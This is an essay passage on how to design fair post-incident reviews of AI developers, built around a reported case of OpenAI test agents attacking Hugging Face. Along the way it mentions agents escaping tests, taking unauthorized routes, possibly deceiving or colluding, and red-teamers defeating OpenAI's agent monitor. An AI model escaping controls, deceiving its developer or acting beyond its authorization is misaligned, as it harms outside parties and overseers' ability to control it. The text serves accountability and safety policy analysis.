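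The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting and editing choices, though they stand by their conclusions. Their report may therefore be slightly gentler than one by investigators who didn't need OpenAI's cooperation. Hindsight bias could have made them harsher, but they had little opportunity to show it because they weren't asked whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack.

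Because each record was extremely long, they also used AI agents to read most of the material, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. Their counts are therefore estimates. Their data also lacked a small share of the messages from the agents they were studying. These limitations don't cast doubt on the finding that hundreds of agents took part.

A court may be able to get the records that the investigators didn't see. If OpenAI refuses to produce them, the court has more reason to draw conclusions from the attack itself.

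### What California has to prove

California is suing OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, not for negligence. According to Xinhua, the law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance concerns interference with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people. Neither description includes foreseeability, so the phrase "entirely foreseeable" may matter less in court than it did in the headlines.

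Hindsight seems to matter least to the claim that OpenAI misled the public. The California Attorney General alleges that the company assured people that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The state can try to prove this assurance false by comparing what OpenAI promised with what it did at the time. The missing monitors would be important evidence even if the agents had never attacked anyone. Hindsight could still affect the judgment, because a vague statement about safety may read like a firm guarantee to someone who knows about the attack.

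An unlawful practice is one that breaks some other rule. If that rule requires a company to publish or follow its safety framework, the court only has to check whether OpenAI did so. If the rule requires reasonable care, foreseeability matters again. It may also matter if the court has to decide whether the testing was unfair, which would be hard to judge without asking how dangerous the tests looked and how useful they were.

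The nuisance claim is partly about the future, because California wants the court to order OpenAI to end a continuing danger. In deciding whether to issue that order, the judge can fairly use everything known now, including incidents that OpenAI discovered in October, because a practice may need to be stopped even if nobody was at fault for starting it. Foreseeability is more likely to matter if OpenAI argues that it isn't responsible for what its agents did, or that its testing was a reasonable activity with an unlucky result.

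Smalley reported that California also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The state has sued two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be only $400,000, about as much as the outside investigators spent on OpenAI's models. The total would be far larger if the court counted every person OpenAI had misled. Either way, an order that changed how OpenAI tests its models could cost it more than the penalties.

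If Hugging Face sued for negligence instead, the court would have to decide directly whether a reasonable developer would have restarted the tests on July 7. Hugging Face's lawyers would probably do better to focus on the three earlier signs and the unused monitors than to argue that OpenAI should have predicted the 700 agents.

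## How a post-incident review of an AI developer could be designed

Anyone who judges OpenAI's July 7 restart has to work out what the staff knew that day, mostly from accounts the company wrote after the attack. A better review would begin before anything goes wrong, with the developer recording what it knows and expects.

### Decision records

A decision record is a dated document, finished before the outcome, that sets out the evidence, risk estimates, dissent and reasons behind a decision. For the earlier example of a $20 million round of testing, it might look like this:

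| Entry | What the staff wrote |
|---|---|
| The harm, in terms anyone can check later | A fault in the model does about $1 billion of damage within a year. |
| Best estimate and range | 1%, and probably between 0.3% and 4% |
| Precautions rejected, and why | One more round of testing. It would cost $20 million, and the expected harm is $10 million. |
| Dissent, and the reply | One engineer says 4%, because of an odd result in the last test. The head of safety repeated the test twice and saw nothing odd. |
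| What would change the decision | An estimate above 2%, or a second odd result |

The range matters because it extends past 2%, the point at which the test is worth running. The staff therefore knew the case was fairly close, and a reviewer can ask whether they treated it that way. But a range isn't enough, since a developer that always writes "between 0.1% and 30%" will almost never be wrong. The last row helps a reviewer judge what happened after the release. If the odd result comes back in the third week and the developer keeps the model running, it has made a new decision and can't defend it with the old record.

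Decision records help reviewers avoid both errors, because they allow a careful developer to prove that it took the danger seriously and prevent a careless one from claiming afterwards to have weighed a danger that nobody mentioned. Reviewers can also use them in place of memory, which is unreliable even when nobody has a motive to distort it. *Beyond the ‘Fix-It’ Treadmill*, an article on how software companies use the documents they write after failures, describes developers who used these documents to explain earlier engineering decisions because the engineers had forgotten their own reasons.

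But a record won't remove the reviewer's own bias. In Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments, people who had estimated the risk themselves before learning the outcome still blamed a person more when the same conduct turned out badly. A reviewer who reads someone else's estimate of 1% may just decide it was foolish.

The bigger worry is that lawyers will write the record. A lawyer who expects a lawsuit will prefer "within acceptable limits" to "1%" and would rather leave the dissenting engineer's objection out. A fixed form helps a little, because a number is harder to make vague than a sentence. Reviewers can also treat an empty row as evidence, since a developer with nothing to hide would usually have filled it in. A legislature could go further and keep the candid parts of the record out of damages suits, but then the developer could not use them in its own defense either, which would be a real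 loss for a careful company.

Reviewers also need to know that nobody has edited the record since it was written. The developer can send an outsider a cryptographic hash of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The outsider can later confirm that the record is the original without having read it in the meantime.

### Panels that don't know the outcome

Most people can't ignore a disaster they know about, so it makes sense to ask people who don't know about it. The review manager gives outside experts the file as it stood on the day of the decision. Each expert separately estimates the probability of serious harm and says whether they would have released the model. The committee in the drawbridge experiment was in effect such a panel, and its members were much less likely than the jurors to think the city needed an operator.

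A reviewer who is asked to examine a release has good reason to suspect that it went badly. Gordon (2014), in *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field*, suggests a solution modeled on the police lineup. An expert witness would read several cases and say which, if any, involved negligence. The expert would still suspect that one of the cases had ended badly, but wouldn't know which one.

Besides disguising which release led to the disaster, the decoy files provide a baseline for the panel's judgments. Suppose 12 experts read five files, four of them decoys, and eight would have refused that release. If an average of seven also refused each decoy, the panel is cautious in general, as outsiders who lose nothing from a delay may well be. If an average of two refused each decoy, something was wrong with this release in particular.

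At least one decoy should be a release that the developer made after skipping a cheap and obviously useful test. Gordon would use only decoys in which the decision was sound but difficult, but then nobody could tell whether the panel can recognize a bad decision. If the panel approves the flawed release too, its approval of the real one is very weak evidence that the real decision was sound.

Hindsight can bias the choice of evidence in the file even when the panel doesn't know the outcome. Gordon points out that the people who present a case know how it ended and are likely to pick the evidence that now looks relevant. For example, an odd test result that was on page 300 of the original material may appear on page 3 of the review file. The manager should therefore compile the file by a mechanical rule, such as including everything the people who approved the release had received, in the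 same order.

A rule like that favors a developer that never looked for a danger, because its file will contain no evidence of one. To correct for this, the panel can also say, before voting, what else it would want to know and how much it would pay to find out. If several experts ask for the test that the developer skipped, without knowing that it would have caught the fault, the developer will struggle to dismiss the criticism as hindsight.

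There is little evidence from real institutions on how well blinding works. The nearest equivalent is the split trial. Gordon reports that these trials are rare and tend to turn out somewhat better for defendants, but judges don't choose at random which trials to split.

Some incidents are widely known. Any expert on AI security would recognize a file on agents escaping from a hacking test in July 2026. Gordon thinks it is impossible to hide the outcome in such cases, but the review's manager still has a few options.

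One option is to disguise the case so that reviewers don't recognize it. According to Gordon, who heard it from former members of Israel's intelligence corps, the corps trains its officers with an exercise based on the surprise attack that began the Yom Kippur War of 1973. Trainees get reports very like those available before the war, altered just enough to hide their origin, and estimate the chance of an attack. Year after year they fail to predict it, although the war is one of the most studied intelligence failures in the country. Gordon takes this as a sign that the war may not have been foreseeable.

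The story is secondhand, and it supports a narrower conclusion. A trainee who puts the chance of war at 15% has failed to predict it, but 15% might have been enough to justify calling up some reserves. Likewise, a small chance of harm might justify taking a precaution before an AI release. The manager of a disguised review should therefore ask the panel whether a precaution was justified, as well as how likely harm seemed.

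A better option is to collect the judgment before there is any outcome to hide. Anthropic already has outsiders review some of its published risk assessments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. If one of those models does serious damage next year, a reviewer will be able to read what a competent outsider thought of the danger beforehand.

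If nobody collected such a judgment and a disguise won't work, the reviewers' remaining option is to write out how the same release could have ended harmlessly. Gordon also thinks it probably helps to remind reviewers of those whom the opposite decision would have hurt, though only one experiment supports this. If the developer had delayed the model, these might have been hospitals waiting to use it to find flaws in their software.

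### Reviewing releases that ended well

The developer's successful releases are a good source of decoy files for the panel. If the manager draws them at random, the panel also audits decisions that nobody would otherwise examine.

In the earlier example of 1,000 releases, 972 ended without harm, and 180 of those were careless. A random sample of 50 of the 972 would include about nine careless ones, raising a careless developer's chance of facing a review only from 10% to about 15%. But the largest AI developers make only a handful of major releases a year, so it would be practical to give each release a 30% chance of review. The random selection should take place after the release, so that the developer has to keep every record in good order.

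A sample also lets reviewers estimate how often the same warning signs, such as an engineer's objection, appear when nothing goes wrong, a figure they usually lack.

AI evaluators have started to examine developers without waiting for harm. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during a four-week period, which was scheduled by date rather than prompted by an accident or launch. Later in the year, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*.

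Israeli researchers Beyth-Marom and Zakay proposed something similar for commissions of inquiry, which would have investigated successes on the same scale as failures. Gordon considers this impractical because these commissions are huge and most of the events they examine have no real equivalents. Both objections are weaker for AI releases, because a developer makes the same sort of decision repeatedly and a panel that already has the file needs days rather than months. A fair comparison would be harder to find for a decision that a company makes only once, such as its first release of an agent that can copy itself.

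Reviewers may judge a release more leniently if they know it ended well, which is another reason to mix the sampled files with the rest and hide all the outcomes.

### Scoring many estimates together

A panel can judge whether a developer's 1% risk estimate looked reasonable, but it can't tell whether the estimate was right without a long list of the developer's estimates and their outcomes.

Suppose a developer has made 40 releases and put the risk of serious harm at 1% each time. If the estimates are right and the releases are independent, the chance that none of them causes serious harm is 0.99 to the power of 40, or about 67%. So even a developer that judged every risk correctly would have about a 33% chance of at least one release causing serious harm. The chance of three or more doing so is about 0.75%.

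The table compares this developer with one that also writes 1% but is too optimistic, because its releases really carry a 5% risk.

| Number of the 40 releases that do serious harm | Probability if the true risk is 1% | Probability if the true risk is 5% | Likelihood ratio in favor of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 12.9% | 0.19 |
| One | 27.0% | 27.1% | 1.0 |
| Two | 5.3% | 27.8% | 5.2 |
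| Three | 0.7% | 18.5% | 27 |

If a developer puts the risk of harm at 1% for each of 40 releases and one causes harm, that record is almost exactly as probable under a true risk of 5% as under 1%. A reviewer who looked only at the harmful release would find the harm five times as probable at 5% as at 1%, and would think the developer's estimate discredited. But the other 39 releases were harmless, which is about five times as probable at 1% as at 5%, so the two pieces of evidence cancel out. If three of the 40 releases had caused harm, a reviewer who had initially seen a 20% chance that the true risk was 5% rather than 1% should raise that chance to 87%.

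The calculation assumes the releases are independent. Suppose the 40 releases are really ten models, each released in four versions that share every flaw. One bad flaw then causes four harms, and the chance of three or more harms rises from 0.75% to nearly 10%, even though every estimate is still correct. The reviewers should therefore count separate causes, because three incidents from one broken monitor provide about as much evidence about the developer's judgment of risk as one incident does.

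Most developers' estimates will also vary from release to release. Reviewers can add up the estimates to get the expected number of serious harms. For example, 20 releases at 1% and 20 at 4% should produce about one.

Some developers might inflate their risk estimates to be safe, but they will then spend too much on precautions. In the $20 million example, a developer whose estimate is above 2% must pay for the test or explain why it didn't. If a developer's estimates are too low, it will have more accidents than it predicted, which will worsen its score.

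None of this works for rare catastrophes. Suppose a developer puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 for each release, and the true risk is ten times higher. The chance of 40 releases without a catastrophe is 99.6% on the developer's figure and 96.1% on the true one, so a clean record is little evidence for either. The developer would need more than 3,300 clean releases before its record was 20 times as probable on its own figure as on the true one. At ten releases a year, that would take over three centuries. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence that the estimate was too low, but the harm would already have happened.

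Reviewers can at most score a developer's predictions of the smaller events that a catastrophe would require. Agents try to leave their test environments, and monitors miss planted attacks, often enough for a developer to predict the rates. If those predictions are badly wrong, the developer's estimate of the risk of catastrophe doesn't deserve much trust. Accurate predictions earn it a little trust, though nobody will have tested the developer's guess about the last step, from an escaped agent to a disaster.

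### Finding causes without assigning blame

So far the design covers only whether the decision was reasonable. Someone also has to find out why the harm happened, and the people who know often have the most to lose by explaining it.

American aviation separates finding the cause of an accident from assigning liability and imposing penalties. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents, decides on a probable cause and recommends changes. It can't fine anyone, and it doesn't determine who is liable. Congress has also barred the use of any part of the Board's report in a suit for damages over the accident. In practice, courts still let juries see the investigators' factual findings, such as the state of the wreckage, but not the Board's conclusions about the cause.

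The usual argument for this rule is that pilots and engineers speak more freely when their words won't lead to an official verdict against their employer. The rule also helps limit hindsight bias. A convincing causal story strengthens that bias, and the Board's finding of probable cause is an especially convincing one. A jury that hears only the facts has to consider for itself how things looked before the crash.

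Victims may object that the rule deprives them of the best analysis anyone will do. When the facts are public, it is fair to answer that victims can give them to their own experts. In an AI case the developer holds most of the facts, so a rule that protected an investigator's conclusions would be fair only if it also required the developer to publish its logs. The Board also lets airlines and manufacturers take part in its investigations because they know the aircraft best. This gives them some influence over the findings, but the Board excludes their lawyers and insurers. An AI developer would also have to take part, because it knows its own systems best.

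Hospitals have tried an approach called "just culture", which sorts conduct into honest mistakes, risky habits and reckless disregard of an obvious danger. Managers should console the person who made a mistake, coach the one with the risky habit and punish only the reckless one, regardless of what happened to the patient.

The principle is sound, but people don't follow it automatically. In Lea and colleagues' experiment, participants recommended punishment more often when the patient died, although the conduct was the same. A standard tool of just culture, the substitution test, asks whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same thing in the same situation. Aiyer and colleagues found that the outcome tends to distort beliefs about this. It would be better to put the situation to actual colleagues who don't know how it ended.

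Software companies hold "blameless post-mortems", meetings in which the people involved in a failure explain what they did without fear of punishment. *Beyond the 'Fix-It' Treadmill* describes the usual version unfavorably. A group meets for an hour, someone may be assigned to remind everyone that they are blameless, and the group lists things to fix before time runs out. In an industry survey, 91% of respondents considered such lists the core purpose of a post-mortem. Compiling them is a poor use of the hour if the aim is to limit hindsight bias, because it focuses everyone on preventing the one failure that happened.

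The article contrasts this with a company where a researcher watched 12 engineers for three months. Its reviews spent more time on what people had believed about the system at the time, and why. In one case, a security engineer switched off some options in a shared software library, and days later another team released an update and caused an outage. The company found that its security staff had no way of knowing which versions of the library were in use, and it began tracking them, rather than concluding that somebody should have warned the other team. The lesson would have been worth learning even without the outage. But this was one company, which the researcher had picked because it performed well, and the study didn't measure whether it had fewer failures as a result.

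Critics say that blameless reviews excuse management. If every failure is the fault of "the system", nobody asks who set the launch date or cut the testing budget. Mitchell makes a similar complaint about the recent incidents with AI agents in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, saying that talk of an AI "going rogue" risks obscuring the human decisions that made the incident possible. People had built agents to hack and put them in flawed or permissive environments. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, is more troubled that several developers' agents kept choosing routes nobody had authorized.

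Blameless investigation and accountability are compatible because they address different questions. An investigator can find out why the agents behaved as they did without blaming anyone. Someone must still judge the decision to run the agents and hold responsible the people who had the authority to make it. Safety frameworks make those people easy to identify. A review can fully protect an engineer who describes a mistake and still hold executives accountable for the release. Different people should do the investigating and the judging, since explaining a failure makes it harder to judge how likely it looked beforehand.

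### What exists already

Three arrangements from 2026 do parts of this work.

| | METR's proposal | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A serious incident | Nothing, since the access is continuous | An incident that fits a legal definition |
| Who examines the evidence | Independent researchers, who lead the inquiry or check it in depth | METR staff inside the company | The developer, which reports to a state office |
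| Main question | Why did the agents do it? | How large are the risks, and does the company handle them well? | What happened, and when? |
| Can the developer decline? | Yes | Yes | No |

METR published its proposal on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, developers would log all such incidents and open the worst to in-depth investigation. Investigators would establish which models took part and under what safeguards, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in slightly different circumstances. They would then look for the cause, perhaps a stage of training that had rewarded similar behavior, and assess whether the developer's planned fix would address that cause.

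To do this, outsiders would have to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally they would also retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the behavior disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests starting with narrower ones to establish the basic facts. OpenAI then allowed an inquiry that was closer to the narrow kind and left out the events of May.

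This care is worthwhile because people can easily read too much into an agent's bad action, as they can with a bad outcome. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an Alignment Forum post, argues that harmful behavior alone doesn't show that a model meant harm, and that researchers who looked closely at alarming cases have mostly found innocent explanations.

But METR's questions are nearly all about the agents. Investigators could answer all of them without determining whether the staff should have restarted the test. The simplest improvement would be to give investigators the decision record too. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and hand these over on request. A reviewer can use these to reconstruct what the agent did, but also needs the decision record to find out what the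 staff expected.

Embedded evaluators help in a different way, by being present before the harm occurs. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in making this argument, since it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the point is hard to dispute because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage.

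Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get employee-like access and publish its own risk assessments. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six researchers received company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic gave up any right to block publication, but it can insist on removing information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. One category covers confidential communications with lawyers, so a decision record that passed through the legal department might never be published.

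The arrangement had its first big test three weeks later, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this report, a much broader category than those it had announced. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked to see the missing material, Anthropic refused. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted on Anthropic's behalf that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

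By contrast, Anthropic removed nothing from an October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, although it could have vetoed the whole review. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal Risk Report, so their text presumably contained less that needed protecting. Evaluators who see more internal material may have to leave more of it out of the published review. For a post-incident review, this is tolerable if a court or regulator can later get the full version, but it is a serious weakness if nobody can.

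SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

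These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but they matter less when the aim is to have a dated record of an outsider's opinion. If an evaluator, even a friendly one, wrote "I would wait" on July 6, that note would be more useful to a reviewer than a stern report written in October. But an evaluator who raised no objection has a reputation to protect once harm follows, and may be quick to say that nobody could have foreseen it. Embedded evaluators should therefore give evidence to a post-incident review but not decide its conclusions.

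California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) is the only one of the three that a developer can't refuse. As enacted in 2025, it requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The public can't demand to see the report, but the office is due to publish anonymous summaries every year from 2027.

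The legal definition covers four kinds of incident, and three of them require actual harm. A developer has to report that it lost control of a model if this killed or injured someone. If the same escape hurt nobody, the developer has to report it only under the fourth kind. That kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face may not qualify. The duty to report therefore depends a good deal on luck, and the state will hear least about near misses, even though it could learn from them without anyone having been hurt.

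A short report filed within 15 days can't show whether a decision was reasonable, and that shouldn't be its purpose. But including a hash of the decision record would take almost no effort and would commit the developer to one version of its reasons before lawyers and journalists began to argue about them.

### The $20 million release, step by step

Return to the developer that put the risk at 1%, skipped the $20 million round of testing and released a model that did $1 billion of damage. A review could go through these steps, in this order:

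1. **Secure the evidence.** On the day of the harm, an outsider copies the decision record, the test logs and the messages of everyone who approved the release, and checks the record against its hash.
2. **Build the files.** A manager who has no vote assembles everything the approvers had received. The manager adds three of the developer's uneventful releases, drawn by lottery, and one old release before which somebody skipped an obviously useful test.
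3. **Ask the panel.** Twelve experts who don't know the outcomes each write down a probability of serious harm, say what else they would want to know, and decide whether they would pay for the extra test. Suppose their middle estimate for this release is 1.5% and four of them would pay, compared with an average of three for the lottery files. All 12 object to the old release. The panel can evidently spot carelessness, and it doesn't see much here.
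4. **Find the cause.** Separate investigators trace the fault and confirm that the extra test would have caught it. They don't talk to the panel, whose answer this shouldn't change.
5. **Correct the file if it was incomplete.** Perhaps the investigators discover that the odd test result had come back two days before the release, and that a manager left it out of the record. A new panel then has to see the corrected file. If nine of its 12 members would now pay for the test, the release was unreasonable, because of something the developer knew at the time.
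6. **Use the harm only to fill gaps.** If the logs are complete, the disaster adds nothing to them. If the developer has lost the logs from the final week, the reviewers can ask how much more often such disasters follow when a last test has gone badly.
7. **Score the estimate with the others.** The reviewers set the 1% beside the developer's earlier estimates and count the separate causes of harm.

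Suppose the reviewers find no hidden test result, so the first panel's answer stands. They also find that this was the developer's fortieth release with an estimated risk of 1%, and the second to do serious harm. Before the first of those releases, they would have given a 20% chance that the true risk was 5% rather than 1%. One harmful release among the first 39 would have raised that chance to about 21%. Weighting the two possible risks by their chances gives an average risk of about 1.8% for the fortieth release. The expected harm was therefore about $18 million, slightly less than the cost of the test.

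The second harm raises the 21% to 57%, so the average risk for the next release is about 3.3% and the expected harm is $33 million. The developer should therefore pay for the test this time, although it was justified in skipping it last time.
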